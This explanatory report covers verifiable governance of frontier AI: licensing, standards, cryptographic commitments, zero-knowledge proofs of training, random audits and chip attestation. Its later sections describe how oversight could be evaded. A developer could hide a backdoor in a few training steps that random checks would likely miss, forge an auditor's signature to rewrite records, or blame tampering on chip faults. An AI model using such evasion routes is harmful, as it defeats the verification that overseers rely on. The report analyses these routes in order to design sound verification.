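# Distributed and Cryptographically Verifiable Governance of Advanced AI, Compared with Licensing and Standards

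## What do licensing, standards and verifiable commitments each do?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and technical measures that governments and other outsiders use to influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments can oversee the companies that build these models in three main ways. Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. Under standards-based regulation, governments set duties or technical standards and check compliance, but don't require permission for each model. Under verifiable governance, they ask for evidence that outsiders can check without taking the developer's word.

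Licensing, standards and verifiable commitments all face the same problem, which is that developers know more than outsiders do. Outsiders see only the product and what the company chooses to write about it, while the developer also knows what data it used, how much computing it used, which safety tests it ran and which results it left out of the published report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether the company softened a bad result. Some developers let assessors see more, but under one-off contracts, and those developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

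The gap extends to basic facts. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large models, set out to list every model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and had found 33 by about mid-2025. For many of them, developers had published too little to calculate the number of operations directly, so Epoch estimated it from the models' scores on public benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true figure it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

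Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, even though doing so would close the gap. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists commercial secrets, personal data and the risk that criminals could misuse a system, but adds that these reasons can also be an excuse to evade scrutiny.

### Three approaches

Licensing lets a government authority refuse permission for a model, or attach conditions, before the model is built or before the public can use it. To judge each application, the authority needs information that the applicant holds and staff who understand the technology.

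The European Union's AI Act is the main example of standards-based regulation. A developer whose model exceeds a set size must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't need a permit to release the model. Under the Commission's guidelines on these duties (European Commission, 2025), developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by explaining what they do instead. The Commission can demand information, run evaluations, have a model recalled from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

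Verifiable governance starts from an auditable commitment, which is a developer's promise stated precisely enough, and with enough access, for an outsider to check it. For example, a company might promise that it put 500 named questions about biological weapons to the exact model it now serves, and that the model answered fewer than 5% of them. An auditor with access to the model and the test records could check that promise, whereas "We test our models thoroughly" is too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues used the term "verifiable claims" in 2020 for checkable statements. In their usage, which is looser than in mathematics, the evidence has to make a claim more or less likely but need not settle it beyond doubt.

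### Who decides, and how anyone knows

Licensing and verification mostly deal with different questions. The first is who decides, whether a single authority or several parties who must agree. The second is how anyone knows whether a company complied, which could be from its own report, an inspection or a technical proof. Any answer to the first question can be combined with any answer to the second, as these invented cases illustrate.

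| How compliance is known | One authority decides | Several parties decide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A regulator grants a licence on the strength of the developer's own safety report | Developers in a voluntary association send each other reports of their tests |
| Inspection | A regulator's staff visit the data centre before renewing a licence | Inspectors from two countries count the chips together |
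| Proof | A regulator accepts a cryptographic proof that a training run stayed below a set size | A computing cluster starts only after two of three governments have checked the same proof and signed |

Licensing establishes who decides, but not how that authority can tell whether an applicant told the truth, and a licence granted on a false report still takes effect. Standards-based regulation has the same weakness where it relies on self-reporting. Under European Commission guidelines, for example, a developer estimates the size of its own training run using a method it chooses. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that EU, US and Chinese measures all include self-reporting, and concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

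The board also describes a way to combine the two. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider would check that notification before granting access to large-scale resources. The board notes that this could grow into a licensing system, with registration required for access. The government would still decide who may train, but some of the evidence would come from the computing provider instead of the developer.

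Evidence of this kind need not be cryptographic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. However, this access can expose confidential information. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares human inspectors, who may remember anything they see, with checking software, which all sides can read in advance to confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. Technical proof is therefore more valuable to a company or state with more legitimate secrets to protect.

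Verification can show that a rule was followed, but people still have to decide what the rule should be. If a test is weak, even a flawless proof that a model passed it provides little assurance. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. One example is whether a model has dangerous aims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough for one party to verify its aims to another.

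### The cryptographic tools

Technical proofs use a few tools. Each involves a prover, the party that must show it followed a rule, and a verifier, the party that checks.

The simplest tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change alters it completely, and the design aims to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. If a developer gives a regulator the hash of a test report in March, the regulator can check whether the report it receives in June is identical.

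A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a piece of data at a given time without revealing it. Suppose a developer used 24,000 chips and wants to put that number on record without disclosing it. If it published a hash of the number alone, a rival could hash every whole number up to a million and look for the match. So the developer picks a long random number r, keeps it private and publishes the hash of r and 24,000 together. To "open" the commitment, the developer reveals r and 24,000, and anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

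*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the two key properties of a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from a piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data (hiding), and the developer cannot later claim that it was made from different data (binding). An AI company could commit in this way to its training data or to its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer could still commit to a falsified training log, and the commitment would show only that the log had not changed since.

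Training data comes in millions of files, and a verifier may want to check just one. A Merkle tree handles this by hashing the files, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. With four files A, B, C and D, and H for the hash function, it looks like this:

```
                 root = H(ab, cd)
                /                \
        ab = H(a, b)          cd = H(c, d)
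         /       \             /       \
    a = H(A)   b = H(B)   c = H(C)   d = H(D)
```

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that file C was in the set, it gives the verifier C and the hashes d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. Files A, B and D stay private. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from two for four files to about 20 for a million.

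Digital signatures add a way to identify the author of a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. If an evaluator signs the statement "the model with this hash failed 12% of the tests" and the developer changes 12 to 2, the signature no longer matches. Even someone who has collected many of the evaluator's signed statements should be unable to forge a new one. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who copies it can sign as the owner.

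For decisions too important to leave to one party, a quorum signature is valid only when a minimum number of independent parties have signed, such as two of three. If a developer, a national regulator and a foreign safety institute each hold one key, and a computing cluster runs only on a message signed by two of them, no single holder can start the cluster or block it. In general, if k of n parties must sign, the arrangement withstands k − 1 dishonest signers and n − k absent ones. Requiring three of three would guard against two dishonest parties, but one lost key would prevent the cluster from running.

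A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment because the prover never has to open anything. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the standard illustration, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without saying which is which. The verifier holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red.

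In modern versions, the prover computes a proof once, and anyone can check it without further interaction. An AI company might prove that a particular answer came from the model it had committed to, so that a customer can detect a cheaper substitute without seeing the weights. Researchers have also built proofs of training, but Balan and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet linked proofs about data, training and use into one unbroken chain. A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so it cannot show that the company has no undeclared model elsewhere.

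The last tool, attestation, relies on hardware rather than mathematics. An attestation is a device's signed statement about what software or model it is running. The chip keeps a private key in isolated memory and uses it to sign a hash of what the operator has loaded. A remote verifier then compares that hash with the expected one. Attestation is usually paired with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined used this kind of technology to inspect each other's code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Anyone who relies on an attestation is trusting the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. Harack considers current products probably good enough for commercial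 models but would not rely on them against a determined great power.

### Measuring a training run

Many proposed rules apply only above a certain size of training run, so a verifier needs a measure of size. The usual one counts floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single sum such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model the estimate is short:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

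Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

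6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is nearly four times 10²⁵, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. It is also well below 10²⁶, the threshold that Erben, Negele and colleagues preferred in a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the European Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP. Having two methods helps with verification because the inputs can come from different parties. The developer declares the parameters and tokens, the data centre's owner knows the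 chips and hours, and any mismatch between the two estimates would need explaining.

Adding up training compute is easier than deciding what to count, and a verifier has to check both. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows the usual practice and counts only the active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters of which 50 billion are active, counting them all would overstate the compute twentyfold. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but allow developers to leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learned. They also accept an error of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under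 the European threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over it.

### From verifiable claims to verifiable compute

Calls for verifiable commitments grew out of disappointment with ethics principles. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published such principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone acted on them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". In a 2020 report that followed a workshop the year before, Brundage and colleagues sorted possible remedies into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional remedies included outside audits, rewards for finding flaws and the sharing of incident reports. The software remedies included tamper-resistant logs of how a developer built a system. For hardware, the group asked chip makers to add protected execution to specialised AI chips, which then lacked it. Nvidia has since added it to its Hopper and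 Blackwell chips.

In one of their smaller proposals, which proved influential, they asked at least one laboratory to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. If a company owned far more computing power than its declared projects had used, they explained, an auditor with such figures could ask where the rest went. They did not recommend requiring every developer to produce such full accounts, because the work takes money and effort and it was unclear how to judge whether it had succeeded.

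By 2024, computing power had become central to the debate over AI governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why it suits oversight better than data or algorithms do. Outsiders can detect its use, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Regulators can count chips and measure their output. Very few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC alone produces roughly 90% of them. Heim and Koessler, in GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, added that regulators can measure compute early in a model's life, before there is anything to test. Scher and Thiergart proposed a method for answering the auditor's question of 2020, in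 which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Proponents of using compute as a basis for regulation acknowledge its weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues concede that large runs would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain in their study for the Joint Research Centre that newer models gain much of their ability from extra computing during use, which a count of training operations misses, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, provided that regulators revise the threshold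 regularly.

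## What can a developer prove about a training run without revealing the model?

Training a model means repeating almost the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone with the starting weights, the data and the exact procedure could repeat every step and see whether the same model came out. But this would take as much computation as the original run, and the checker would end up with a copy of the model.

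Since 2021, researchers have been looking for a check that costs less and keeps the model private. They can now prove individual steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). Nobody can yet prove a full frontier training run, but a design from June 2026 describes how that might work and what it might cost.

### Logs that a verifier can re-run

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log as they train. The log contains copies of the weights from different points in the run, a list of the data that led from each copy to the next, fingerprints of that data, and settings such as the model's architecture. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved copy. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which applies the method to a privacy question,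 gives the condition for a valid log:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the weights at point i, xᵢ is the data used next, g is the training procedure, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The log passes if, at every point, the recorded weights are within a tolerance ε of those the verifier gets by re-running the training.

The method needs a tolerance because the same step, run twice on the same chips, usually gives slightly different numbers. The tolerance also helps a forger, who can replace a model's true history with a series of weights in which each entry is close enough to what training would have produced. Another group published an attack within five months, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) followed.

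Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for developers who want to prove ownership of a model and for customers who pay someone else to train one. In both cases, the verifier can reasonably see the weights and the data. A regulator's problem is harder because the developer wants to keep both secret. The developer may also be hiding a second run, and even a perfect log of the first would not show what else the same chips were used for.

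In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to that problem. A chip's firmware (its built-in software) would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how training produced those weights. The chip would save copies regardless of which run was under way, so the developer couldn't simply choose which run to document. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

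Shavit wanted to keep models, data and training settings confidential, but the plan depended on a new variant of proof-of-learning, and researchers had already attacked the original. Re-running part of a training log also requires a computer that handles the real weights and that both the developer and the inspector trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because the developer could do all the computing itself and hand over only the proof.

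### What zero-knowledge proofs can manage so far

*zkDL* (2023) claimed the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. It uses a special method for one of the simplest operations in a neural network, replacing negative numbers with zero, because proof systems don't handle that operation naturally. It also combines the proofs for different layers and training steps, so the prover doesn't have to follow the order in which training happened. The system worked for models with tens of millions of parameters.

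*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is the source of that last figure and also collects results for later systems. ZKML proves that a given answer came from a given model, and took about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters and needs just under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass, in which data goes through the model once to produce a prediction. VeriLoRA proves a complete fine-tuning step, including the adjustment of the weights, in about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but the fine-tuning method it covers adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

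These times are far too long for frontier training. At zkLLM's speed, proving just one forward pass from each step of a 100,000-step run would take almost three years. That is for a model about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1, and it leaves out the weight updates. Peigné and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, on how countries could verify AI agreements, which estimates that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. A $100 million run would then need $50 trillion of computing. Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs for the same reason in 2023.

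Fine-tuning is more manageable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that also covers rules about data, such as a list of permitted samples or a quota. The proof fails if the developer uses a barred sample, skips or reorders an update, changes the settings or exceeds the quota. The verifier learns that the developer followed the rules without seeing the data. According to the overview *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can also combine the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a whole run.

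The same overview describes a shortcut in which the developer skips the training steps and proves only that a committed version of the model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The computation required for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. This could expose a developer who passed off an untrained model as a trained one, but it wouldn't help enforce a rule about training compute or forbidden data, because many different runs can lead to the same score.

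Balan and colleagues point out that most zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret. Balan and colleagues also describe two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that saved effort by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. The 2026 design also depends on this random sampling.

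### Why the arithmetic doesn't match

Computing overhead is one obstacle. Another is that most proof systems use different arithmetic from AI chips, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A common format in training, BF16, keeps only eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. With so much rounding, the order of a sum matters. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

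(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is lost when the machine rounds 1,004 to 1,000. In the second, the two 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, depending on which part of the chip finishes first, so proof-of-learning needed a tolerance for small differences in the results.

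Zero-knowledge systems work in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. Nothing is rounded, and the order in which numbers are added does not affect the result. To prove something about a model, existing systems first convert its numbers to whole numbers, for example by storing 3.142 as 3,142, and then prove that the converted calculation was done correctly.

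Peigné and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for a single answer from a finished model. It is harder to accept in training, where small differences can build up because each step starts from the result of the last, and where the verifier wants to know what the chips actually did. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* holds only within tolerances for this conversion. Such tolerances don't necessarily make cheating easy, but forgers exploited one in proof-of-learning.

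Rounding also rules out a shortcut. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. A verifier can check that A × B = C without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list of numbers r and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. For tables as large as those in Llama 3.1, this takes thousands of times less work. With floating-point numbers, however, the two sides round differently, so the test rejects honest results.

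### A design for a full training run

Peigné, of an AI policy laboratory in Paris, and two computer scientists at Sorbonne University propose to prove the floating-point calculation itself. Their proof splits each number into three whole numbers, its sign, exponent and digits, and checks that the chip followed the standard rounding rules. Proving every operation would take far too much computation, so the developer records the whole run but proves only the parts that an auditor picks at random.

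Before training starts, the developer publishes one hash:

commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(initial weights) )

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and each root is the top of a Merkle tree. The specification describes one complete training step, including the model's architecture, the order of the data, the rounding rules and the source of any random numbers. The auditor sees only the specification's hash. A public program checks the specification inside the proof, which avoids the problem that Balan and colleagues raised. An auditor could still work out the number of layers and the model's rough size.

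So far the developer has only declared what it intends to do. To connect the declaration to real chips, the auditor picks random items from the committed data. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. It can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which items the auditor will choose.

At every training step, the chips compute a Merkle root for six intermediate results in each layer. For Llama 3.1, which has 126 layers, they hash about 35 gigabytes per step. The developer publishes the roots in a chain where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the developer can't later insert, remove or alter a step without changing every entry after it.

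A dishonest developer could still invent a complete and consistent set of records for a run that never happened. The design therefore includes an independent device on the network cables that hashes the traffic between servers. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so the developer's records have to match the traffic on the cables. Building a device that both sides trust is a separate hardware problem. The device also can't record traffic between chips inside the same server.

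The auditor's choices have to stay secret until the records are final, or the developer could cheat only in the parts that won't be checked. Before training, the auditor commits to a random number. After the last step, it signs the end of the chain, which makes the records final. Only then does it reveal the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check. If the developer can't produce the material for one of them, it fails the check, and the auditor doesn't pick a replacement.

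For each chosen step, the developer loads the stored weights, reruns the step and feeds the results into the proof program. The program confirms that each value belongs to the published Merkle root, then recalculates a random selection of values from each table. The weights never leave the developer's machines, and the proof is about 200 kilobytes, which the auditor can check on a laptop in milliseconds.

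The same machinery can enforce a limit on training compute. Each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step t)

F(t) is the number of operations up to step t, and the proof is valid only if F(t) does not exceed the limit the developer declared at the start. Developers could make similar commitments about the number of steps or the share of the data that a public filter flags as dangerous.

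### What it would cost, and what is missing

For a model like Llama 3.1 with a $100 million training budget, Peigné and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by about 2 to 10%. Most of the increase would pay for determinism, which means forcing the chips to add numbers in the same order every time so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. Hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5%. Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost around $14,000, while checking a single operation would cost about $12. More than 10,000 checks, most of them small, would cost roughly $326,000 in total.

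The developer would also have to store the model's weights from each step that might be audited. One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copies from the most recent 100 steps would need 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. But an auditor who picks steps after the run has ended may choose any of them, and keeping all 100,000 copies would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead save occasional copies and recompute the steps in between, or have the run audited in short windows and discard old weights after each one.

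The group estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The main measurement behind these estimates is the overhead of determinism for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, which ranged from 1.6% for short texts to 8.2% for longer ones. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips. Large runs also tend to split single layers between the chips in a server, and existing ways to make that deterministic reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The group proposes new software to avoid this loss but hasn't yet tested it in a full run.

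The biggest gap is that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof, in real floating-point arithmetic, of the training step that calculates how to adjust the weights, even for a model with only a million parameters. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and accept that they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle. Until this problem is solved, the 36-month timeline looks more like a target than a forecast.

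Hardware faults also complicate verification, because chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning. A run of this size could have between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An honest developer would then fail some checks, and a dishonest one could blame deliberate changes on faulty chips. The auditor would need a statistical method for telling faults from deliberate changes, which doesn't exist yet.

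The design also leaves out much of what developers now do. It covers only the first and largest stage of training, and only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, the model selects which parameters process each token during training, so the developer would have to record and prove those selections too. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on scores given to its own answers. That data doesn't exist when the developer makes its commitment, and the scores may come from another model with its own training history. Peigné and colleagues think the design could be extended to both, and suggest starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can score the answers. The design also doesn't cover training across several data centres. It currently suits Llama 3.1, from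 2024, better than many later models.

### How much random checks can catch

Suppose a share f of the steps is false, and the auditor checks k steps at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false step is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For a run of 100,000 steps, this gives:

| Share of false steps | Number of false steps | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Chance of detection with 1,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
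|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 99.996% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% | 10% | about 30,000 |

At $14,000 per full step, 300 checks would cost $4.2 million. The 30,000 checks needed to find ten false steps would cost $420 million, over four times as much as the training run. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion.

Random checks work well for rules about compute, because anyone who breaks such a rule by a wide margin has to cheat on a large part of the run. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use data outside the commitment, and seven checks of the input data have a 99% chance of finding one. If it trains on 10% more, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. Larger models and extra steps are even easier to spot, because a larger model produces weight tables that don't fit the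 committed specification, and extra steps produce extra network traffic. Peigné and colleagues estimate that an audit limited to the compute threshold would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

Small changes are much harder to find, and some matter a great deal. Suppose a developer uses ten training steps to teach a model a hidden response to a secret phrase. If a run the size of Llama 3.1's (15.6 trillion tokens) took 100,000 steps, those ten would contain about 1.6 billion tokens. An auditor making 300 checks would have a 3% chance of noticing. If the developer needed only one step, the chance would be 0.3%.

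The same limit applies inside each step. The design checks 4,605 values from each table, which would almost certainly reveal a change to 1% of the table's values. If the developer changed only 0.01% of them, the chance of detection would fall to about 37%. Peigné and colleagues accept this and call their system "detection-grade", meaning it would catch large-scale cheating but can't guarantee that every step was done honestly.

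More checks wouldn't help if the harmful material were in the committed data from the start, because every step would follow the specification and every proof would be valid. The developer could also prove that a public filter flags less than a set share of the data, but the usefulness of that proof depends on how good the filter is and how low the limit is. In a run the size of Llama 3.1's, a limit of 0.01% would still allow 1.6 billion tokens of flagged text.

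Proofs of training therefore suit some rules much better than others. They could provide good evidence that a declared run stayed below a compute limit, but weaker evidence that it contained no small but dangerous addition. They don't show what the finished model can do, so a developer would need separate evidence that the model had undergone a safety test. They also don't detect runs that the developer never declared.

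### What if the cryptography weakens?

All these methods assume that nobody can find two files with the same hash or sign a message with someone else's key. Researchers test such assumptions by trying to break them, and in 2026 AI models became good at this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

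More serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat, and that the flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, set to replace methods a quantum computer could break. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

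Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected from a US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory of 2 December, which tells operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain older methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the advisory lists the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, but not RSA, an older method, or the larger curve P-384. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In a post on SMBlog, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University also inferred that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough.

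Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, so it might have published the same list without any new attack. The joint statement confirms that the discovery was real, but doesn't settle which of them is right about the curves.

For proofs of training, the hash functions matter most. The design by Peigné and colleagues uses SHA-256 for the network traffic and Poseidon, a newer function that takes less computation inside a proof, for the model's intermediate results. The public statements contain no mention of a weakness in either. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, which is some indirect reassurance about SHA-256, because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from ordinary hash functions, including SHA-256. This reassurance doesn't extend to Poseidon,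 which isn't part of the standards, but the design would let a developer use a different function instead.

Signatures are a more immediate concern. The auditor signs the records before the developer learns which steps will be checked, so that the developer can't later change them unnoticed. If Valsorda is right, a developer might be able to forge a signature made with a 256-bit elliptic curve. It could then wait for the auditor's choices, rewrite the records to suit them and forge the auditor's signature on the new version. An auditor who had kept a copy of the original would notice, but another government that relied on the signature alone might not. The design doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme, so an auditor could use ML-DSA, one of the new NIST standards. Where that isn't yet possible, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap.

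The proofs themselves mostly depend on hashes. Peigné and colleagues mention an optional outer layer, Groth16, that uses pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. Valsorda sees its inclusion as another sign of trouble with 256-bit curves, since most pairing-based systems use curves of about that size. A cautious developer could leave this layer out.

Otto (2026) concluded in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be ready to change algorithms quickly and shouldn't rely on any single one. That is harder for training records than for a website. A website can replace its keys, but a commitment made in 2027 may still be needed to settle a dispute in 2035. If its hash function began to look weak, the developer would have to commit to the same data again with a stronger one before anyone could forge the original, so it would need to have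 kept the data.

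## Can chips and data centres supply trustworthy evidence?

The computers that train a model may be able to supply evidence sooner and more cheaply than zero-knowledge proofs. AI chips already count their own operations, and the data they exchange travels over cables that someone else can monitor. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, calls purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and proposes adding verification hardware to the chips instead.

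The developer often owns these computers, so a verifier has to decide whose hardware to trust. With attestation, the verifier trusts the company that made the chip. With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, both sides trust a new device whose design they can inspect. With network taps, each side relies on electronics it supplied itself, and the few shared parts are simple enough to check under a microscope.

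### Attestation on chips already on sale

An attestation is only as good as the chain of signatures behind it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the links in this chain. For a server with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip.
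2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and refuses to run any that doesn't.
3. Hardware keys in the chip and in the server's main processor sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary "session" key.
4. The session key signs all the code and data that the operator loads afterwards.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the signed record with the developer's detailed logs.

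Each step depends on the ones before it, so anyone who extracted the secret key could sign a false record that would still pass the later checks.

In 2024, the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, demonstrated a system of this kind called AICert. As Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain, it uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component found on most server motherboards. As the server starts, it hashes its firmware and main system files, and the TPM adds each hash to a register. Software can't simply write a chosen value into this register. It can only extend the existing value:

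new value = H(old value ‖ new hash)

The final value therefore depends on every item and the order in which they were loaded. If an operator changes one system file, the value no longer matches the one the verifier expects. AICert then ties the training procedure, the data and the finished weights to these measurements, and produces a signed certificate. A verifier who has the training data can hash it and check that the hash matches the certificate.

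The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data. No third party had audited AICert, and nobody had tested how well it would withstand an attack. A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether anything in it is harmful, and Aguirre and Millet list the detection of poisoned data as future work. Their claim that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is therefore too strong.

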